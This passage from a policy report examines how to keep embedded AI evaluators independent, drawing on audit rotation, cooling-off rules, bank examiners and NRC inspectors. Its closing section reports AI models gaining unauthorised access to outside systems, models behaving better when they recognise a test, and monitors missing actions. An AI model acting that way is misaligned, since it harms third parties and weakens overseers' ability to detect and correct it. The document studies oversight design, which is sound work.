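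Replacing the whole organisation is harder, because few organisations have the expertise. If four evaluation organisations rotated among four developers, each developer would get a new team at every change, but after four turns every evaluation organisation would know every developer's secrets. Developers might respond by giving all of them less access, which would lower *s* for everyone. For now, organisations could more easily move individuals between companies and let a second organisation repeat the most important part of an assessment every few years. Knowing that its work might be repeated could make the first organisation more careful, as a successor's arrival seems to have done for departing partners in China.

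### Waiting before taking a job

Rotation does not stop an evaluator from hoping to join the company when the term ends. US law addresses this problem differently for auditors and bank examiners.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars an audit firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or chief accountant worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the current audit began. An auditor can therefore accept such a job at once, but the client may have to find another audit firm. EU rules instead restrict the individual, requiring a key audit partner to wait two years before taking a senior management post at a listed client.

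For bank examiners, the US rule also applies to the individual. Congress passed it in 2004, after a Senate investigation into Riggs Bank, which had given a senior job to the official who had led its supervision. The rule covers anyone who served as a bank's senior examiner for at least two months of their last year in the post. For a year after leaving, they may not accept pay from that bank, or from a company that controls it, as an employee, director or consultant. Violators risk a fine, a ban from banking for up to five years, or both. Junior examiners may join the bank immediately.

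A cooling-off period can also protect a developer's intellectual property if it covers jobs at competitors. The US rules for auditors and examiners do not cover jobs at rival companies, because hoping for such a job gives an overseer no reason to be lenient with the company under review. But an evaluator who has read one developer's training methods could be very useful to another. Charnock and colleagues therefore list cooling-off periods as a way to protect both intellectual property and evaluators' independence.

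A cooling-off rule meant to protect an evaluator's judgement has to cover jobs at the company being assessed, and has to start early enough to prevent job negotiations during the assessment. If the rule is meant to protect trade secrets, it has to cover jobs at the company's competitors, but it only needs to last as long as the secrets stay valuable, which could be less than a year in a field where methods date quickly. A developer has an interest in protecting its secrets, but it may want to hire the evaluators who assess it.

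A contract that barred evaluators only from joining the assessed company's competitors could do harm. An evaluator who had assessed OpenAI could not join Anthropic or Google for a year, but could join OpenAI the next day. OpenAI would be the only one of the three able to hire the evaluator during that year, which would give the evaluator more reason to please it. The waiting period for joining the assessed company should therefore be at least as long as the one for joining its rivals.

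### Leniency or a display of toughness

People usually fear that an overseer who wants a job with the company they oversee will be lenient. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found this among credit analysts who left a rating agency to work for a company they had rated. It compared their ratings of that company with another agency's. Before moving, the analysts became more generous to their future employers relative to the other agency. They did not inflate their ratings of other companies, so general generosity can't explain the result.

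A similar pattern appears in patent examination, which is closer to the technical judgement that AI evaluators make. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Examiners also seem to have been more lenient with other firms that might have hired them. This suggests that the prospect of a job can influence decisions before any offer is made.

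Lawyers at the SEC, the US markets regulator, mostly did the opposite. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured each case's aggressiveness by outcomes such as the damages collected and whether the chief executive was a defendant. Cases were more aggressive when the lawyers on them later joined law firms that defend clients against the SEC. Lawyers based in Washington were an exception, with some evidence of leniency.

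Ambition could explain both patterns, because its effect depends on what the future employer wants. A company gains directly from a high credit rating, so an analyst who hopes to work there has a reason to be generous. A law firm sells expertise in fighting the SEC, and an SEC lawyer can show that expertise by winning hard cases. Those wins also make clients more aware of how dangerous the SEC can be and how much they need a good defence. Consistent with this explanation, *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that investment banks were more likely to hire rating agency analysts whose ratings had been accurate.

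None of these researchers assigned careers at random. Able lawyers may win larger cases and get better jobs without thinking about the jobs while they work on the cases. Ability is a harder explanation to apply to the credit analysts, because their ratings became more generous specifically for the company that later hired them. But an analyst may have come to admire that company through familiarity before thinking of working there. Familiarity would then have caused both the generous rating and the move, and a waiting period would have prevented only the move.

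Career history may also be a poor guide to who becomes lenient. Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, surveyed government inspectors of Australian nursing homes and measured how far they identified with the industry, sympathised with homes' difficulties in meeting standards, and lacked toughness. People often treat all three as signs of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. Yet inspectors who showed one sign did not reliably show the others, and moves between government and industry explained little. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends more on the situation than on the type of person, and that banning moves between government and industry would be a mistake. However, their measures were mostly self-reported attitudes, and the experiments on auditors' bias give reason to doubt such reports.

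AI developers hire people who are good at finding flaws in models, so evaluators who hope for a job have a reason to show off that skill. An evaluator might impress a company by discovering a clever way around its monitoring, but annoy it by concluding that it should delay a release or that its leaders ignored a warning. This could make evaluators lenient on management even when they are tough on technical faults, and lead them to spend a month on an ingenious attack when a dull check of who reads the alerts would have revealed more. A long list of technical findings is therefore not evidence that an evaluator was willing to criticise the people in charge.

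A short waiting period may do little to reduce these incentives. Suppose an evaluator expects a job at a developer to pay an extra $300,000 a year for the next five years, or $1.5 million in total. A one-year wait cuts that gain by only a fifth, to $1.2 million. The wait would have a larger effect if the company were unwilling to hold the job open, which seems plausible in a field that changes quickly. But a company that values an evaluator highly could promise the job for the following year.

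A waiting period also does not deal with what happens after someone moves. Menon and Williams (2004) found that US companies with a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director reported larger unexplained accruals than other companies. Auditors may trust a former colleague too much, or the former colleague may know which items they are unlikely to check. When someone leaves an evaluation organisation for a developer, the organisation should keep that person's friends off its next assessment of that developer, however long the person waited before moving.

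### Current terms for AI evaluators

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols for outside assessors. The first four assessors are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The strength of these protections depends on whether the cooling-off periods cover jobs at OpenAI as well as at its rivals, and on whether a disclosed conflict keeps someone off the team or is only recorded.

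The main terms that Transluce has published for its own assessment allow OpenAI to screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest before they start, but don't mention a waiting period. OpenAI has good reason to reject an evaluator who is about to join a rival, but much less reason to reject one who wants to join OpenAI. Transluce or an outside body would be better placed to check for the second kind of conflict.

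Bak-Coleman, citing METR's disclosures, reports that one evaluator on METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. The employment question on the AEF-1 checklist covers only simultaneous employment, so METR could correctly answer no. METR's disclosure let readers know about the talks, but it did not remove the evaluator's reason to please Anthropic.

Recent jobs can create similar doubts. Bak-Coleman also notes that a researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and then helped with a report that covered OpenAI, and that the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job. He compares the standard with that of the journal *PNAS*, which treats competing interests from the four years before submission as relevant. A former employee may defend systems they helped build, own shares in the company or resent it. But they also know where the company's problems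 are likely to be.

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, so that people would also have to wait before assessing a company they used to work for. US government ethics rules are milder. For one year, federal employees should normally stay out of matters that involve a former employer, but they can work on other things. An evaluation organisation could do the same by hiring someone from OpenAI and sending them to assess Anthropic first. They would be judging their former employer's rival, which is also a conflict of interest, though probably a smaller one once they have sold any OpenAI shares.

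Rules on ownership, such as Anthropic's condition that evaluators hold no equity in the company, don't cover the hope of a job there. An evaluator who owns no shares could still expect to receive many if the company hired them.

Government evaluators are already subject to the rules on job moves that cover other officials. The staff of Britain's AI Security Institute are civil servants. Depending on their seniority and work, they may need permission for a new job for up to two years after leaving, and the government can impose a delay or other conditions. US federal law is stricter about negotiations. An official negotiating for a job with a company may not work on a matter that affects the company's finances without a waiver. A federal evaluator in talks with Anthropic would therefore normally have had to leave the assessment.

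That rule seems the best for private evaluators to copy first. Bias is most likely while an evaluator is negotiating or hoping for an offer, and stepping aside from one assessment is a small burden. An evaluation organisation could require staff to report any approach from a developer within a day or two, and take them off work on that developer until the talks ended. The developer could promise not to discuss jobs with its evaluators during an assessment. Neither rule would cover an evaluator who kept their hopes private, so a waiting period afterwards may still be useful.

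### What waiting periods cost

A one-year ban on joining the leading developers is a serious burden for someone whose skills few other employers need. Charnock and colleagues warn that cooling-off periods could make evaluators harder to recruit. They also oppose excluding everyone with past ties to a developer, and emphasize disclosing conflicts of interest and managing them in proportion to their size.

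Evidence from the US government suggests that people care about limits on their later employment. Some federal restrictions apply only to officials whose salary exceeds a threshold. In the working paper *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao found that salaries cluster just below that threshold, particularly in agencies that regulate high-paying industries. Some officials apparently give up a pay rise to avoid the restrictions. A rule that covered only the most senior AI evaluators might similarly lead good people to refuse promotion.

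A waiting period could substantially weaken the chain from problem to correction. If it deterred the best candidates and lowered *s* from 0.8 to 0.7, *j* × *v* would have to rise by about 14% to compensate. A rise that large seems possible for evaluators who are close to accepting an offer, but unlikely for the many who have no wish to work at a developer and would lose little under a rule they never expected to apply to them.

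Evaluation organisations could reduce the cost by paying people during the wait, as banks and investment funds often do. If three people left for developers each year and each earned $250,000, the payments would total $750,000 a year. A well-funded nonprofit could probably afford this, but a small one might not. The developer that hires the evaluator should not pay, because the payment would amount to starting the job early.

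Private waiting periods may also be hard to enforce. California, where several leading AI companies are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from working in their profession. Its supreme court applied this principle in 2008 to the contract of a former Arthur Andersen tax manager, which restricted him from working for the firm's clients after he left. A waiting period for AI evaluators could fail for the same reason unless a statute required it.

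The US rule for auditors avoids part of this problem because the penalty falls on the organisations. An AI version might let an evaluator join a developer at any time, but bar the evaluator's old organisation from assessing that developer for a year. Both organisations would then have a reason to discourage the move. But a developer could get rid of a strict evaluation organisation by hiring one of its staff. To prevent this, the rule could require the developer to accept a replacement chosen by someone else.

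### Review by colleagues who are not embedded

An evaluation organisation that has too few staff to rotate can have someone else check the work. Charnock and colleagues suggest that staff who are not embedded with the developer could periodically review the findings. These reviewers would not share an office with the developer's engineers or have to work with them after the review. The embedded team could then stay long enough to learn the systems, without yearly replacement.

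Auditors have long used a second partner to review the judgements of the partner in charge. US law still requires both partners to rotate after five years, so the review doesn't fully replace rotation. The reviewing partner also becomes familiar with the client, and with the colleague whose work they approve each year. An AI evaluator's reviewers would also need to change from time to time, though replacing them should be less work than replacing the evaluator because reviewers have fewer systems to learn.

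Reviewers should see the logs, test results and interview notes and reach their own conclusions before reading the embedded team's, as in the two-team test of familiarity. If they start with a finished report, they will tend to accept its framing and look for small errors. The embedded team would have to explain any disagreement in writing.

If the embedded team judges a serious problem correctly 60% of the time and reviewers correct a third of its mistakes, *j* would rise from 0.60 to about 0.73, most of the way to the 0.8 assumed for an overseer with protections. Reviewers who shared the embedded team's assumptions would correct fewer mistakes. No reviewer could correct what the team had failed to notice or write down, so the review would not raise *s*.

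Security rules may limit review by colleagues outside the embedded team. Developers often want embedded evaluators to use company devices and take no copies off site, restrictions that Charnock and colleagues consider reasonable protection in many cases. A colleague at the evaluator's own office might then see only a summary written by the embedded team. The contract should therefore let at least one reviewer inspect the underlying evidence on a secure device, even if that person never works beside the company's staff.

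The reviewers would still work for an organisation that wants the developer to invite it back. They might soften a finding for that reason even if they had never met anyone at the company, or their managers might overrule them, as happened at Arthur Andersen. Reviewers can better resist this pressure if they are able to record a disagreement that their managers cannot delete. For the most serious findings, the organisation could bring in an outside reviewer who does not depend on the developer for future work.

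## Inspectors stationed at banks and nuclear plants

Governments have placed inspectors inside private companies for decades. Charnock and colleagues cite US bank and nuclear inspection as precedents for embedding evaluators in AI companies. These inspectors have powers that AI evaluators lack, but both systems have still failed badly, and investigators later examined those failures in detail.

### Examiners inside large banks

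The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency examines nationally chartered banks. According to its *Banking Supervision and Regulation*, the Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own banks and the state-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System. Regional Reserve Banks do most of the Fed's daily supervision, and the New York Fed oversees several of Wall Street's largest firms.

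A bank examiner works for one of these agencies and has a legal right to enter the bank. Under federal law, the Comptroller's examiners can examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. At the largest banks, a team stays for most of the year, reading internal reports, meeting managers and testing whether the bank's controls work. The team's leader reports to senior officials at the agency, who usually move the leader to another bank after about five years. A separate law, described earlier, makes senior examiners wait before taking jobs at the banks they oversaw.

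The agency gives the bank a confidential rating and tells it what to fix. If the bank refuses, the agency can fine it, restrict its business or remove its managers, but an examiner can't do any of these things alone. Banks pay for much of this work through compulsory fees, which they can't withhold from an examiner they dislike. They have a little more influence over who regulates them. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved from the Comptroller to another regulator by changing its type of charter.

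### Deference at the New York Fed

After the 2008 financial crisis, New York Fed president William Dudley asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to review the New York Fed's supervision of banks. Beim worked with a small team of the Fed's own staff and relied mainly on interviews with people involved in that work. He delivered his confidential *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* in 2009.

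Beim found that supervisors deferred too much to banks. As a result, they looked less hard for problems and didn't press banks firmly enough to fix the ones they found. One manager recalled seeing capture set in within three weeks of the start of an assignment at a bank. If that is typical, a rule that reassigns supervisors after five years acts far too late to prevent it.

Beim also found that staff were afraid to speak up inside the Fed. Some waited to learn what their boss thought before giving an opinion, and people stopped raising objections after their superiors had overruled them a few times. The Fed valued consensus so highly that concerns could weaken as they passed from one level to the next. Beim recommended hiring experts who would speak their minds, even if some of them proved disruptive.

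Beim held his interviews just after a disaster, so hindsight may have shaped the answers. He also had no comparison group of supervisors who worked at a distance from their banks, so he could not measure how much of the deference came from sharing a building with bankers. The staff's fear of speaking up is easier to separate from their closeness to the banks, because they were afraid of their own managers.

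### The Segarra recordings

Carmen Segarra seemed to be the kind of examiner Beim wanted. Fortune's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) describes her as a direct and passionate lawyer with more than 13 years' experience helping banks follow the rules. The New York Fed hired her as one of a group of new specialists, placed her at Goldman Sachs, and fired her after seven months.

Segarra had concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She sued the New York Fed and her bosses, claiming they had retaliated against her for refusing to withdraw a negative finding. According to ProPublica, a judge dismissed the case because the facts did not fit the statute she had sued under, without ruling on whether retaliation had occurred. In a statement quoted by PBS, the New York Fed said it had fired her "based entirely on performance grounds".

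A document in the lawsuit revealed that Segarra had secretly recorded her colleagues. ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes* reports about 46 hours of recordings, from November 2011 to May 2012. ThinkAdvisor's *‘Regulatory Capture’ by Wall Street Caught on Tape?* (2014) reports that in one meeting her boss repeatedly tried to get her to back down from a negative finding about Goldman.

The recordings prove that he pressed her to change her conclusion, but not that he did so to please the bank. Goldman had some written material on conflicts, and he may sincerely have thought that she was overstating the problem. Correcting junior examiners is part of a manager's job, but a good correction would have left a written record of her evidence and his reasons, which someone above them both could have compared.

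In another recording, examiners discussed a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander that troubled some of them. One worried that hard questions might put Goldman on the defensive and discourage it from disclosing such things in future. The Fed had legal power to demand the information, but this examiner still treated it as if it depended on Goldman's goodwill. An AI evaluator has much better reason to think this way, because evaluators often do depend on the company's goodwill.

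### Moving decisions away from the examiners' office

The Fed had begun to reorganise its supervision before the public heard the recordings. In 2010 it created a national committee to coordinate oversight of the largest firms, with members from Washington and several Reserve Banks. The New York Fed also placed more senior staff and specialists at the banks, which is why Segarra was at Goldman. In 2015 the Fed published the committee's structure. Each large firm had a dedicated team, but staff from elsewhere in the Fed compared the firms and reviewed the team's conclusions.

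After the recordings came out, Dudley told sceptical senators that supervision was stronger than ever. The Federal Reserve Board had by then announced its own review, which ProPublica describes as a check on whether senior officials heard examiners' views. The Fed's own inspector general examined the same issue in 2016 and found that employees' willingness to share their views still varied between Reserve Banks and between teams. Central reviewers can stop one bank's team from becoming too lenient, but they can't consider objections that nobody on the team is willing to raise.

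### Whether examination reduces risk

Supervisors spend more time on banks that are already in trouble, so comparing heavily and lightly examined banks would give a misleading estimate of what examination achieves. The studies below use differences in examination that arose for other reasons.

| Study | Source of the difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rezende and Wu (2014) | US law required more frequent examinations of banks just above a size threshold than of those just below it | More frequent examination led to smaller loan losses and higher profits |
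| Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) | The largest banks in each Fed district get extra attention, even when banks of the same size elsewhere do not | Banks with more attention held less risky loans and had steadier results, without slower growth or lower profits |
| Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) | A savings-bank regulator moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983 and lost most of its supervisory staff | Savings banks in the district took more risk than similar ones elsewhere |
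| Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) | The Comptroller closed some local field offices | Banks those offices had supervised borrowed more and became likelier to fail than similar banks nearby |

The four study designs have different weaknesses, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that examination reduces risk. The closure of field offices is the most direct evidence about closeness. The loss of local knowledge and quick communication seems to have mattered more than any gain in independence. If nearby examiners had mainly become friends of the banks, moving them away should have made the banks safer, or at least no riskier.

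However, having examiners in a local field office is different from stationing them inside the bank. Only a few of the largest banks have permanent teams of examiners, too few for a comparison of this kind. All four studies also measure examination by agencies that could punish a bank, so they can't show how much of the effect would remain if the examiners could only give advice.

In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) compared state and federal examiners' ratings of state-chartered banks that alternated between the two on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. The researchers found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs in banking. State regulators instead seemed to give more weight to the local economy, an interest that examiners can share with a bank even when they are independent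 of it.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* traces the programme to a trial in 1974. The first 20 permanent inspectors started work in 1978. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC expanded the programme, which covered every operating site by 1981.

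Federal rules, reproduced by FindLaw, require the plant to give inspectors a private, rent-free office. Inspectors must also get "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have shown identification and met the security and radiation rules. Plant staff are not allowed to warn one another that an inspector has arrived. Charnock and colleagues want similar access for AI evaluators, but it would depend on the developer's agreement.

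The NRC says that on a typical day an inspector visits the control room, reads the operators' log, watches tests and repairs, and asks staff about safety concerns. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) assigns two inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. Inspectors and visiting colleagues must also spend at least 50 hours a year at each site during nights, weekends or holidays, on a schedule the plant can't predict.

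Resident inspectors report to managers in one of the NRC's regional offices, who talk with them several times a week. They can't close a plant themselves, but the NRC can fine the owner, change or revoke its licence, or order a shutdown. In its first 28 years, the NRC ordered only one operating plant to shut down, after finding control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987. In 2004, fees from the companies it regulates covered about $546 million of its $626 million budget, but the companies had no say in which inspectors the money paid for.

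Inspectors usually live near the plant and may meet its workers at school events or in shops. The NRC discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose existing relationships. Each inspector must also spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism", and a manager must assess each inspector's objectivity every year. The manager looks at whether the inspector checks the company's information independently and how plant staff respond to questions.

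Managers must also ask the plant for comments on the NRC's work. This can expose a rude or incompetent inspector, but it also lets the company complain about a strict one. The policy partly addresses this problem by having managers establish whether a complaint is valid before they act on it.

### From five years to ten at one site

The NRC has twice lengthened the time an inspector may stay at a plant. In 1997 its staff said that a five-year limit "appears to have contributed to maintaining objectivity" (NRC, 1997). The next year the commissioners changed the limit to seven years, citing "the realities of the budget situation" as the reason for not going back to five (NRC, 1998).

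In September 2025 the commissioners raised the limit to ten years because they were struggling to fill the posts. *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (Hanson, 2025) points out that the old rule forced inspectors to move at least every seven years. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that seven resident offices fell below 90% staffing in 2025, although this was an improvement on earlier years.

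A ten-year limit could improve oversight by reducing vacancies, even if it made some inspectors more sympathetic to the plant. But neither extension was based on evidence that inspectors' judgement stays sound for longer. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025) calls for a later assessment of the change's effect on recruitment and retention, but not on objectivity.

An inspector can also return to the same plant. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) investigated a complaint about a resident inspector who had earlier held the same job at a neighbouring plant with the same owner. Between the two postings, the inspector had worked for several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving that owner. The second posting broke no rule, because in 2024 the NRC had allowed repeated tours even without a break between them. But the inspector general found the NRC's guidance on objectivity inconsistent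 and warned that this could create the appearance of a conflict of interest.

The 2026 manual normally discourages sending inspectors back to a plant where they were previously stationed. A return requires at least four years in other assignments and a written justification. An inspector could still spend ten years at a plant, four elsewhere and ten more back at the plant, for a total of 20 years there out of 24.

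### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized cavity in the six-inch-thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten away the steel over at least four years. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the pressurised water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the plant could have run for another two to 13 months before the lid failed.

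*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, examined why the NRC had missed the damage. The NRC's resident inspectors had seen signs of it. During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, an inspector saw an image of rust and boric acid on the lid. Boric acid had also clogged air monitors in the plant. But the inspectors did not know that these signs could mean serious corrosion, so they did not fully report them to colleagues who might have recognised the danger.

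This looks more like a failure of knowledge and attention than of independence. Sympathy for the owner, FirstEnergy, might have made an inspector more willing to accept a harmless explanation, but an inspector with the same training and no friends at the plant could have made the same mistake. An inspector based elsewhere would probably not have seen the deposits. In the chain from problem to correction, the inspectors' presence raised *s*, but their lack of specialist knowledge lowered *j*, and they had little reason to raise an alarm about something they thought was minor.

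The NRC also consistently rated FirstEnergy a "good performer" while the lid was corroding, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. This resembles familiarity, but at the level of the whole agency. Because the rating depended partly on what inspectors found, and a good rating led to less inspection, an early mistake could go uncorrected.

Officials above the inspectors then made a separate mistake. In August 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks, the NRC asked owners of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its planned refuelling at the end of March 2002. The NRC drafted an order that would have closed the plant by December, but agreed to let it run until mid-February.

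GAO found that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant, and had used rules meant for licence changes instead. The NRC had first concluded that several safety factors were not met, and never made clear whether that conclusion had changed. It underestimated the risk, but even its estimate exceeded the level it generally accepted. The NRC took more than a year to give its reasons for the decision.

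The NRC and its inspector general disagreed about the motive. The inspector general found that staff had considered what an unplanned shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. The NRC (2003) called the inspector general's report "seriously inaccurate and misleading" and said that drafting the order had been prudent preparation for a situation that did not arise. A regulator can reasonably consider a company's costs when the danger is small, so doing so does not prove capture. But the NRC had a poor estimate of the danger, so it had no sound way to weigh the danger against the cost.

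In a 2006 settlement with the US Justice Department, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC in autumn 2001. The NRC had told GAO that the agency must rely heavily on plant owners for complete and accurate information.

The corrosion went on for at least four years, while the NRC's compromise added about seven weeks. Poor attention was therefore mostly to blame for the hole. Inspectors could not interpret what they saw, and the agency did not tell them what to look for. The decision to delay was still alarming, because the people who made it knew about the possible cracks and had the power to act.

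### What the NRC changed afterwards

NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* made 51 recommendations. The agency required more thorough examinations of reactor lids and trained inspectors to recognise the effects of boric acid. But it rejected GAO's advice to write specific guidance on shutdowns, saying that sufficient guidance already existed. It also declined to develop a way to detect early signs of declining safety, as GAO had advised, because it said this would involve it in managing the plants.

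NRC policy also forbids inspectors to track or chart minor issues, a rule the agency emphasised in a 2005 revision. This keeps them focused on serious matters and stops them from harassing a plant over trivia. But a slow leak can look minor each time someone sees it, and the danger becomes clear only from the pattern. An AI evaluator should keep a record of minor issues, because a monitoring system could fail just as gradually, by missing a few more actions each month.

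More recently, senior managers' closeness to the industry has caused trouble. In August 2019, people from the nuclear industry asked senior NRC managers at a private meeting to halt a series of fire experiments, and a manager stopped them that day. The NRC later ran the experiments under essentially the same procedures, duplicating about $377,000 in costs. Its inspector general found that the managers had not properly documented their contacts. Rules that keep resident inspectors away from plant parties would not have prevented this.

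In March 2026 the NRC voted for a leaner inspection programme. Its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says that the changes, together with changes made in 2025 and others proposed for security, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, and cites the industry's improved performance. Resident inspectors will take over some areas from visiting specialists, and the NRC has told its staff to provide any training the inspectors need.

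The cuts follow the same reasoning as at Davis-Besse, where a good record led to less inspection, although twenty-five years of better performance is stronger evidence than one plant's good rating. The cuts also make generalists responsible for more of the kind of technical judgement that failed there, so inspection will depend heavily on their training.

### Comparison with AI evaluators

The table compares these inspectors with the outside evaluators who began working inside AI companies in 2026.

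| | Bank examiner | Nuclear resident inspector | Embedded AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | Statute | Statute and federal rules | Agreement with the developer |
| Source of pay | Public agency, largely from compulsory fees or its own income | Public agency, mostly from compulsory fees | Own organisation, often from donations |
| Power to compel | Agency can fine the bank, restrict it or remove managers | Agency can fine the owner or order a shutdown | None, beyond what the contract provides |
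| Employer outside the inspected firm | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AI evaluators resemble bank and nuclear inspectors only in having an employer outside the company they examine. Segarra's dispute was with her outside employer, so an evaluation organisation should protect staff from its own managers as well as from the developer. For example, an evaluator who refuses to drop a finding could have the right to send it, with the manager's reply, to the organisation's board.

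Several other practices need no legal power. Evaluation organisations can send each embedded evaluator to another company for a week a year, if the companies agree, and have a manager watch how the evaluator deals with the developer's staff. They can also pass odd but apparently minor observations to specialists, a practice that might have revealed the corrosion at Davis-Besse years earlier. The evaluator and developer can write down which findings would justify delaying a release before an assessment starts, whereas the NRC tried to settle that kind of question when an expensive shutdown was already in dispute.

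Unannounced inspection is harder to copy. Charnock and colleagues list it as one option for AI, and an evaluator with permanent access to system logs could check a randomly chosen night or team without telling anyone. But a developer that can end this access can stop the surprise checks after one goes badly, whereas a nuclear plant has to keep admitting its inspector.

The duty to answer truthfully also depends on the law. FirstEnergy's subsidiary paid $28 million partly because lying to a federal agency is a crime. A developer that misleads an invited evaluator may only be breaking a contract, and the evaluator might hesitate to sue a company whose cooperation it needs. Until a law creates a similar duty, evaluators should rely less on written answers than the NRC did and check the important ones against raw records.

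The NRC's limits on friendship are also easier to follow because its inspectors have legal powers. A resident inspector who turns down a barbecue invitation keeps the same access to the plant and the same salary. An AI evaluator who does the same may receive fewer useful hints, and the developer may prefer someone friendlier next time. Evaluators can still refuse private friendships, but they need guaranteed access to make up for what they lose.

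Legislators could give AI evaluators a legal right of entry without the authority to stop a release. That right alone would remove much of an evaluator's fear of losing access. Nuclear inspectors can already go almost anywhere in a plant but must persuade the NRC to close it. The government body that received AI evaluators' warnings would need its own technical experts and clear rules for acting on them, or it could repeat the NRC's mistakes of 2001.

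## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. Unlike nuclear inspectors, these evaluators have no legal right to enter, so what they can see and publish depends on the companies' promises and on the contracts that followed.

### From a three-week pilot to public pledges

Before 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models that were almost ready for release. Apollo Research gives several reasons why such tests miss some of the worst risks. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a badly behaved model could do harm during that time, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

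Evaluators also had limited control over what they published. According to contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025, evaluators needed the company's written approval before publishing. The contracts treated both the outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms as confidential, so an evaluator bound by them could not have explained the terms to readers without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several were published after such reviews.

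METR's three-week test of Anthropic's agent monitoring, described earlier, took place in March 2026. Charnock and colleagues call it the first embedded assessment at a frontier developer. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data. The incident was so large that they had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and the agents were often unreliable.

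A company can discover a problem while preparing evidence for outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an example. In July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident in it. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. METR's involvement gave Anthropic's staff a reason to go back to the records, though they might eventually have found the fourth incident anyway.

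In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In the passage Gyges quotes, Amodei says the evaluators would verify that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment and training of its models. He committed Anthropic to providing this access whether or not its rivals followed. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

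The companies made a looser promise to the US government. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Anthropic describes it, they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A developer could arguably keep that promise by hiring a firm to read its documents for a week. In November, OpenAI presented its programme as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the company did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

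### What evaluators and researchers asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September, six days after Altman's pledge. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Jacob Steinhardt, the head of Transluce. The letter defines employee-like access as access to the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces that senior employees use for comparable risk assessments. It also asks for candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. It allows exceptions only for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

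The letter would let a company redact a report for publication only within a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators should also be able to speak to the company's board promptly and without management filtering what they say.

The letter sets out principles but leaves most of the practical arrangements open. Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, published a more detailed design the same month. It covers what evaluators should examine, how they should gather information, when they should come and how long they should stay. It also covers the terms of the work, publication, and where evaluators can take a concern that the company ignores.

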